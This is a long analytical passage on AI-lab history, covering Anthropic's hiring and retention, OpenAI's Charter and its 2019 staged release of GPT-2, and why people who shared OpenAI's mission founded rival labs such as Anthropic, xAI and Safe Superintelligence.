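If Anthropic's screening found people who cared about its mission, those people should be less likely to leave. Huxiu reports that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay for two years, the highest figure among comparable AI companies. It also reports that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

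These numbers appear to come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and should be treated with caution because an investor has no access to the companies' personnel records. How the firm identifies an engineer or dates a departure can change the result. Company size also matters if the ratios compare numbers of people. OpenAI has 8,000 employees and Anthropic has 5,300, so if individuals at each were equally likely to switch, about one and a half times as many people would move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Size therefore explains only a small part of an eightfold difference.

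Money could explain more of it. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it had many jobs to fill, and its shares were rising in value. That gave OpenAI engineers who wanted to get rich a good reason to move there, and Anthropic employees with unvested stock a good reason to stay. The retention figure can't separate the effect of the mission from that of the money, because it comes from a period when people had both reasons to stay. To separate them, one would need to see what people did when Anthropic's shares were falling or when another company offered much more.

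### Believers or good performers?

An applicant loses nothing by saying they would accept the loss of all their stock, so asking about it identifies believers only if people who don't care about the mission reveal that in their answers. A pay cut of $500,000 is a better test, because someone who doesn't value the job that highly will refuse it, though it also excludes believers who can't afford it. Anthropic's interviewers presumably ask about past dilemmas because a convincing history is harder to invent than an opinion.

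Applicants can prepare for this too. Some pay more than $4,000 for coaching before interviews at the leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, who runs an interview-preparation business, told Bloomberg that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars if "your salary goes up by $200,000". Much of this coaching is technical, but candidates could also rehearse moral dilemmas.

A made-up example shows how the mix of applicants affects who gets hired. Suppose that half of the applicants care about the mission, and that the interview passes 80% of those who care and 40% of those who don't. Two thirds of the people who pass will then care about the mission. If high pay attracts more applicants who don't care, so that only a fifth of applicants do, the share among those who pass falls to a third. If coaching then raises the pass rate of those who don't care to 70%, the share falls to about 22%, barely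 above the 20% that choosing at random would give. The interview would have to become much more accurate just to keep the staff as committed as before.

One candidate wrote on Blind that when asked whether they would be happy if the stock went to zero, they honestly said no. They wanted to do good and act ethically "while building a sustaining business", and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is only the candidate's impression, and we don't know whether the answer led to a rejection. If it did, the candidate was penalised for being honest. Most people would be unhappy to lose millions of dollars, and someone who admits it may be more likely to report bad news at work than someone who claims not to mind.

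The question may still be useful even if many applicants fake their answers and the interviewer can't tell. Everyone who joins has heard that Anthropic might one day stop work for safety reasons and that their shares could become worthless. If that happened, they would find it harder to complain that nobody had warned them. Some people who dislike the idea may also decide not to apply. OpenAI's version has no right answer, so candidates have less reason to pretend, but it is also less clear what would make someone fail.

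Neither company appears to have published evidence that people who do well in these interviews later behave differently from people who do badly. Anthropic would find this hard to study even in private, because it doesn't hire the people who fail.

In a post on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to name it to the companies they turn down. He had described the method in 2024, saying that after a rival hears the same reason about five times, it "gets really sick of it" and sets up a team to do the same thing. If this works, Anthropic loses the recruiting advantage and the practice spreads, which is what he says he wants.

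These explanations could be better evidence of motives than interview answers, because the recruits already have the job. But their new boss asked for the explanations and suggested what kind of reason to give, so someone who chose Anthropic for its stock is unlikely to say so in the letter.

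## How did the mission shape work inside OpenAI?

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a document of about a page that set out what its mission required. OpenAI described it as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organisation. OpenAI's leaders cited the Charter when they explained their decisions.

### The Charter's four principles

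By AGI, the Charter means systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. In their emails, the founders had wanted to build AGI before Google did, but the Charter, taken literally, made OpenAI indifferent to who built it, as long as it was safe.

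Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the beneficiary's interests first. Beneficiaries can usually sue a trustee who fails to do this, but humanity can't sue OpenAI. OpenAI expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. It set up its for-profit arm the following year.

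The Charter's principle of long-term safety committed OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other laboratories to use it. Its principle of technical leadership meant staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The second principle justified most of the work. A researcher training ever larger models and a colleague who wanted to delay their release could both claim to be carrying out the Charter, which has no rule for deciding between them.

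The last principle was cooperation with other institutions. In 2018 this still included publishing most of OpenAI's research, but OpenAI expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It thought sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

### The promise to stop competing

The most unusual commitment, listed under long-term safety, was to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

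In the earlier example of a race, cutting corners raised a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60% but lowered its chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 80%. A team that counted only its own safe victory as a success still gained by doing it. Suppose the team also counts a rival's safe victory, and the rival has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that somebody wins safely is 90% if the team stays careful and 84% if it cuts corners, so the team has no reason to cut them.

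That result depends on how much the team trusts its rival. In this example, cutting corners becomes the better choice if the team thinks the rival has less than a 30% chance of a good outcome. Some of OpenAI's founders had feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, so they might well have put DeepMind's chance below 30%. The Charter let OpenAI judge which projects were value-aligned, so if it distrusted all its competitors, none would qualify.

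The trigger is hard to apply too. OpenAI would have to estimate another project's odds of success, even though that project's best work would probably be secret and OpenAI's own staff disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. Two labs at about the same stage might each conclude that the other wasn't ahead. The Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

Amodei pushed for this clause, according to notes he took at the time, which The New Yorker obtained and Tech Brew summarised in April 2026. He also wrote that preserving it was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto such a merger. If that is right, about a year after making the promise, OpenAI needed an investor's consent to carry out its strongest form, though it could still have helped a rival in smaller ways. Amodei now runs a competitor,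 but notes he took as an employee are better evidence than his later recollections would be.

### Who wrote it, and who had to follow it

Amodei also seems to have been one of the main contributors to the rest of the Charter. A Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished in 2026 says he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the Charter than Amodei, discussed it on a podcast.

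The same account describes an argument in the autumn of 2017 that bears on the cooperation principle. A policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate AI companies, then help them work with the US government towards some international arrangement. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money, because OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When asked which ones, he proposed the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilising the world order. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered resigning.

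Both men could claim to be preventing a dangerous concentration of power, but they disagreed about whether an American laboratory should favour America. The Charter, published a few months later, refers to a "global community" and names no country.

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 for MIT Technology Review. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she reported that Brockman recites the Charter "like scripture" and that employees' pay "is tied to how well they adhere to it". The Next Web's summary doesn't explain who judged this or how much money was at stake. "Adhere" could mean knowing the text and speaking well of it, or objecting to a project that conflicted with it, and the two would reward quite different people. Either way, staff had a financial reason to treat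 the Charter with respect, so their praise of it is weaker evidence that they believed it.

### From openness to secrecy

In the mission statement in its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share openly. In its later Charter, OpenAI instead wrote that it expected to publish less. Sutskever had privately told Musk in 2016 that this would happen.

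OpenAI's founders feared both that one company would own powerful AI and that someone would misuse it. Giving AI to everyone would address the first danger but increase the second. The founders could therefore switch from sharing AI to restricting it if they came to see misuse as the main danger, without changing their minds about what AI would do.

In early 2016, people close to OpenAI were already arguing about what to tell the public about AI, in a San Francisco house that Amodei shared with Holden Karnofsky. According to the Wall Street Journal, Brockman insisted that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei, who hadn't yet joined OpenAI, thought they should tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that Amodei and Karnofsky didn't want the public to know. Years later Amodei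 was one of the most outspoken people on AI's dangers, so the disagreement may have been more about timing than Brockman thought.

Hao wrote that by the time of her visit, the company was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and with its image. She found a mismatch between what it stood for in public and how it operated in private, though she didn't dismiss its humanitarian aims. Earlier that year, OpenAI had made its first big public decision to hold research back.

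### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. On familiar subjects it produced something reasonable about half the time, but it also made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

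On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model, the training data or the training code. It released a paper, the code for generating text, and a model about a twelfth of the size. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, and automate spam and phishing.

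These are ordinary crimes and nuisances, far less serious than an AGI dictatorship. But OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less, and said the decision might mark the beginning of concerns that would grow. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

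### The objections

Some researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called it irresponsible fear-mongering. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement but had given academics no access. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and independent experts couldn't check them.

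EFF also found the evidence thin, since OpenAI had published a list of possible harms but no proper assessment of the risk. It objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program publishes it only after the manufacturer has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text, though, and OpenAI had given no date for releasing the model.

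Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that the policy would hurt the wrong people, because well-equipped wrongdoers could rebuild GPT-2 from the paper while students and academics with few resources would go without. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that such wrongdoers could rebuild the model. It argued that even a temporary delay had some value.

In *OpenAI*, an open letter to the company published in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang made a more general case for release. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. He concluded that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make it widely known.

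This argument works better for photographs of world leaders than for spam, which does harm by its volume even when most people recognise it. Scepticism can also do harm, because people who learn to doubt everything they read will doubt true reports. OpenAI could publicise what GPT-2 did without releasing the model, and more or less did. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, while people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

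Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, gave a simpler defence in a live discussion on This Week in ML and AI, which VentureBeat reported. They said they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

### What nine months turned up

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four versions.

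| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Credibility rose much less from the third model to the fourth than from the second to the third, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. But OpenAI had reported in August that in an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for any of four ideologies.

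Detection was also difficult. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use without other checks. Suppose, for example, that one article in a hundred is synthetic and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 written by humans, so only about 16% of the flagged articles would be fake. If it classified 99.9% of both kinds correctly, that share would rise to about 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

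The harm OpenAI had feared didn't show up. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The company found people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill, and it saw no sign of them writing code. Interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early burst of discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning about misuse had attracted some of the people interested in it.

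For nine months most people could get only the smaller models, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence about the largest one. Governments and skilled criminals also don't usually plan on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule out misuse by such groups.

By November the delay had also lost much of its purpose. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Other laboratories had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. A few other groups, including the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had taken a similarly gradual approach with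 their own models, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's approach influenced others.

### The argument about what GPT-2 had meant

OpenAI later described its caution as a mistake it had learned from. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company recalled that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. It had believed the only way to prepare was to practise on existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as the example. It now expected gradual progress, so it favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

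Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that GPT-2 had been an early case of iterative deployment and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He thought OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone with a concern, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would stop shipping.

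OpenAI's 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. It listed misuses that were already possible and didn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. It did treat the decision as practice for stronger models, but people who expect gradual progress might want that practice too. Brundage describes an incremental release, which fits what OpenAI ended up doing better than what it first announced. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

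In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Although the harm didn't come, the worry may have been reasonable at the time, because nobody had yet tested how people would use such a model. In 2023 OpenAI was promising more caution than many users would like as its systems got closer to AGI, and was ready to change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks began to outweigh the benefits.

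Iterative deployment let OpenAI open its products to hundreds of millions of people while keeping the workings of those products secret. In his 2026 principles, Altman promises to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, but he does not promise to publish research.

### Sayings and customs

Altman's comparison to the Manhattan Project, in his first email to Musk, suits this later secrecy better than it suits the open laboratory he launched. It also brings in the government, which figured prominently in the founders' imaginations and apparently in Sutskever's plans. In 2023 Sutskever told his team, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments everywhere to want the technology so badly that its makers would need physical protection.

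According to Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarises Hao's findings, the remark comes from her book *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed about 250 people, including some 90 current or former OpenAI staff and executives. A secondhand quotation loses its tone, and Sutskever may have been partly joking. But the remark follows from the founders' beliefs. If the first AGI brings a lasting advantage, a government would have strong reason not to leave it in a San Francisco office building.

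Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book, apart from an indirect post by Altman shortly before it came out. The company's silence doesn't confirm the story, since a company may think that a denial would only help sell the book.

Hao also remembers people joking in the early days that every employee would give a different answer about what AGI was and what OpenAI was trying to do. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, she argues that such a vague mission is easy to reinterpret. The Charter defined AGI, but its phrase "most economically valuable work" set no clear threshold.

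Under the contract that paid for OpenAI's computers, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were originally due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so lawyers needed a firmer definition of AGI than the Charter's. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined it as a system able to earn investors about $100 billion in profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording through several versions and concluded that the companies had dropped the clause in April 2026.

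### How the leaders describe it now

Staff still use the phrase "feeling the AGI". Fidji Simo, who joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its product business, explained it in a post on the company's tenth birthday as a deep belief that AGI is possible and worth building, because intelligence has driven every major leap in human progress. In their emails, the founders also saw AGI's power as a reason to fear it. Simo discusses risk elsewhere in the post, but the phrase as she explains it expresses only hope.

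In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, Simo describes a company that still has the culture of a laboratory. Researchers follow their own interests, and one or two people's pet project can redirect the company. Products are "steps along the journey to achieving AGI", and staff often debate whether a successful product would distract from the mission. Simo was a new employee writing a tribute to her employer for its anniversary. Her claim about products is also hard to test, because at a company with 800 million weekly users almost any product could count as a step towards AGI. A list of profitable products that OpenAI had turned down for the sake of the mission would be more persuasive.

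Simo writes that safety is everyone's job at OpenAI, unlike at companies where a separate safety team acts as "a gatekeeper" just before launch. Sharing the job may well catch problems earlier, but a separate team can block a launch, and in 2015 Altman wanted a Safety Board with that power, a "second key". When The New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That’s not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. One representative's answer is poor evidence of what thousands of people work on, but Brockman probably would not have given it in 2018.

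Altman's five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They differ in emphasis from the Charter, which uses the term AGI 12 times. The principles use it twice, despite being longer. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing, and collaborating for a period is a much smaller commitment than helping a rival to win.

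He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. He doesn't say what has become of the assist clause, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

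## Why did people with the same mission found rival labs?

People who shared OpenAI's aims have mostly become competitors, although the Charter's promise to help a careful rival assumed they could end up working together. Since 2010, people who thought AGI was both coming and dangerous have founded at least five companies to build it, and former leaders of OpenAI started three of them.

The build-first argument can easily be reused to justify founding another lab. Its last premise is that one's own group would do better than whoever would otherwise get there first, which in 2015 meant Google. An OpenAI employee who accepted the other premises but lost faith in Altman could make the same argument with OpenAI in Google's place.

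| Lab | Founders' stated reason | Whom they distrusted | Main safeguard | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | To solve intelligence as a scientific problem | Nobody in particular | An ethics board, promised by Google | Failed |
| OpenAI (2015) | To spread AI's benefits widely | Google and Hassabis | A nonprofit in control | Survives, with a 26% stake in the business |
| Anthropic (2021) | To put safety ahead of products | Altman and Brockman | A promise not to train models it couldn't make safe | Dropped |
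| xAI (2023) | To understand the universe | OpenAI and Google | A truth-seeking AI, and benefit corporation status | Benefit status dropped |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | To build safe superintelligence and nothing else | Altman | No products before then | Under reconsideration by 2025 |

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He also called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", as NZEDGE reported in *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. The article quoted his view that humans would probably go extinct and that technology would play a part. In the interview he went on to distinguish extinction within a year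 of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of the first at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg had a reason to build AI anyway. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it, he saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. One reader objected that people can study a design without building it. Legg also worried that once the danger became widely known, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Four years later, Legg's own lab frightened the founders of OpenAI.

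Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for their first investors. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, according to *Book Review*, a blogger's account of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Peter Thiel, who had donated to Yudkowsky's institute, became an early backer. So the movement that had once planned to build its own friendly AI helped a company with far better engineers get started.

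Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million and agreed as part of the deal to create a board to review AI safety and ethics. Suleyman had pressed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. The founders lost most of their bargaining power with the sale, and afterwards could only ask Google to keep its word. The Wire's review of the book describes how every governance experiment in it failed, including an independent panel for DeepMind's health work and Hassabis's dream of an international laboratory like CERN.

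*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that developed AI, and to show the results to the public only after solving the big problems. That plan depended on DeepMind staying far ahead. Five months after people took up ChatGPT, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Legg kept telling job applicants how soon AGI might come and what could go wrong. TIME reported that these conversations left Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief operating officer, worried about her children's future.

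OpenAI's founders wanted their lab to be "everything DeepMind and Google were not", as Fortune (2023) put it. DeepMind's safeguard depended on its owner, so they chose a nonprofit, which has no owner. But a nonprofit still needs money, and in 2019 OpenAI began taking it from Microsoft. Musk had disliked dealing with Microsoft from the start. In 2016, he wrote that the terms of a proposed partnership made him "feel nauseous", according to emails in Transformer.

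### How Amodei lost trust in OpenAI's leaders

In his 2017 interview with Wiblin, Amodei had described OpenAI as a good place to think about safety. Within months he was considering resignation.

One early grievance was over dismissals. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. One of those dismissed later helped found Anthropic.

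The next disagreement was over selling AGI to governments, which Amodei thought close to treason. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the AI labs, added detail in The Atlantic in September 2026. Five people told him that Brockman and Sutskever had planned to auction rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and spend the money on research. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to atrocities and would make OpenAI lose its moral legitimacy. 龙 summarises Roose's article in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

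OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Both descriptions could refer to the same discussions. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary, the idea began as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later became a competition for early access.

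Amodei's complaints about Altman were mostly about honesty. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman promised, but he had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but the power to fire Altman gave the two men some control. Later, while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 with selected customers, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers. He said he then found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. He had also discovered that Microsoft could veto the merger clause he cared about most.

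In early 2020 Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. He said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

Amodei wrote down many such episodes. The notes that The New Yorker later obtained run to more than 200 pages, according to Tech Brew. He concluded in them that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The notes are better evidence of his distrust than of Altman's conduct, because someone who keeps a file on his boss will record the lies and leave out the days when nothing went wrong.

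Other quarrels had little to do with safety or honesty. Amodei got angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He also kept Brockman off the language-model project. He told a staff meeting that the project's lead researcher, Alec Radford, didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, the email to the board said Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

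There was also a dispute about money. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband and then a member of OpenAI's board, was "irked by the move to for-profit", according to a message from Zilis relaying what Altman had told her. Karnofsky ran a large philanthropic fund, and Altman mentioned $100 million as the amount it might give if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though Karnofsky hadn't committed to anything.

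### "The Divorce"

In late 2020 a group around Amodei began planning a company in a private Slack channel. They discussed which researchers to take, where to find money, how many chips they needed and what to call the business. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

In his last weeks he wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

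The two sides negotiated how many employees and whether any research papers the departing group could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching, and what each could say about the other. People called the talks "The Divorce". That December, the group announced its departure at a company-wide video meeting. Jack Clark, who ran policy, typed "I love you all" in the chat. Seven screens went black as OpenAI removed the group from the meeting, closed their accounts and locked their laptops.

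In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao traces the split to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. According to The Decoder, Amodei says he left because he no longer believed the leaders were sincere, not over technical matters. These explanations fit together quite well, since leaders who recruited people by talking about catastrophe and then gave it less weight in their decisions would look insincere to those recruits.

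### Who left and who stayed

Dario and Daniela Amodei and Clark founded Anthropic with Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and several other OpenAI employees joined them. Olah had led research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and most of that research at OpenAI stopped when he left. But many of the people who left had worked on making language models bigger and better. In 2017 Dario Amodei had written a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale, and his group had built GPT-2 and GPT-3 on that idea.

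The Reflection team, the main alignment group apart from Olah's, had seven members at the time of the split. By August 2022, four still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Hilton pointed this out in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* to correct the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic.

None of those seven people joined Anthropic, which suggests that safety wasn't the only thing dividing the two camps, but the group is too small to prove much. If each had independently had a one-in-four chance of joining, the chance that none of them would is 0.75⁷, or about 13%. With even odds, it falls below 1%. So it is unlikely that most of the team wanted to follow Amodei and were free to, but a sizeable minority may have. Team members may not have been free to leave, since the two sides had bargained over how many people could. Hilton later added that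 the fact that none of the seven joined didn't by itself give a complete picture of the split.

### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Anthropic publicly makes a version of the build-first argument in which careful developers need only be among the leaders. It also argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers must be able to work with such models to study those dangers.

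Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues to keep it secret, helped start the Manhattan Project and then tried to restrain the use of the bomb. He used to give new employees a history of how the bomb was made. VandeHei reads him as feeling he must build AGI before reckless people do, but can't tell whether the reckless people are China or Altman. The difference matters because fear of China would be a reason for American labs to pool their work, while fear of Altman is a reason to compete with OpenAI.

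The argument also depends on labs being able to afford safety. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety and sales, because businesses value trust and reliability. This is true of some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' details, but no single customer has much reason to pay for a lower risk of human extinction, because everyone else would get the benefit free. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that by February 2026 Amodei was admitting that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure.

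Anthropic did hold back at least once, when it built a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it. According to the *Book review* on LessWrong, OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch its own chatbot. Holding back therefore lost Anthropic the lead without achieving the intended delay. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry.

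### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business is today. In 2023 it set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake who were to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. That year it also promised, in a published policy, not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

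Anthropic created its trust in response to a problem at DeepMind and OpenAI, where the people promising to be careful also needed a rich partner's consent. But Anthropic, like them, has taken billions from large technology companies, including Google. It wrote its policy in response to OpenAI's Charter, which never said when safety should stop the work.

A later version of the policy dropped the firm promise, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026). Kaplan said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company, acknowledged pushing for the change. Kaplan's reasoning follows from the build-first argument. If less careful companies carry on, a pause by the careful one only lets them get ahead, though that was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

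When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its prospectus disclosed that the seven founders hold a single special share, through a company called Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of the votes. This can stop outside shareholders from forcing Anthropic to put profit first, but it doesn't protect anyone from the founders. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had objected to giving Musk a path to absolute control, whatever his intentions. Sharing control among seven people is safer than giving it to one if they are willing to vote against each other, but these seven include a brother and sister, and all of them left OpenAI together.

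Even people who share Anthropic's goals disagree about the result. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, credits the company with bold stands and a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Nolan reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

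### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful models for six months. He complained that OpenAI and Google were teaching their systems to be politically correct, and said he would build one that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. This is a weak safeguard, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists do with the mice they study.

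Musk also made xAI a benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024, three months after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. OpenAI, apparently unaware of the change, still cited xAI's structure in 2025 as a precedent for its own. In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with X, his social network, and valued xAI at $80 billion, The Information reported.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other directors had tried to remove Altman. He had compiled memos on Altman's conduct, one of which opened with a list of alleged habits, starting with "Lying". In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built its only planned product, a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't interfere with safety. Investors still expect a return eventually, so the plan mostly postpones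 that pressure. It also gives up what OpenAI says it learns by releasing systems gradually. In a November 2025 interview Sutskever said he might change the plan, partly because he now saw value in letting the public experience powerful AI before it was finished.

### Distrust or ambition?

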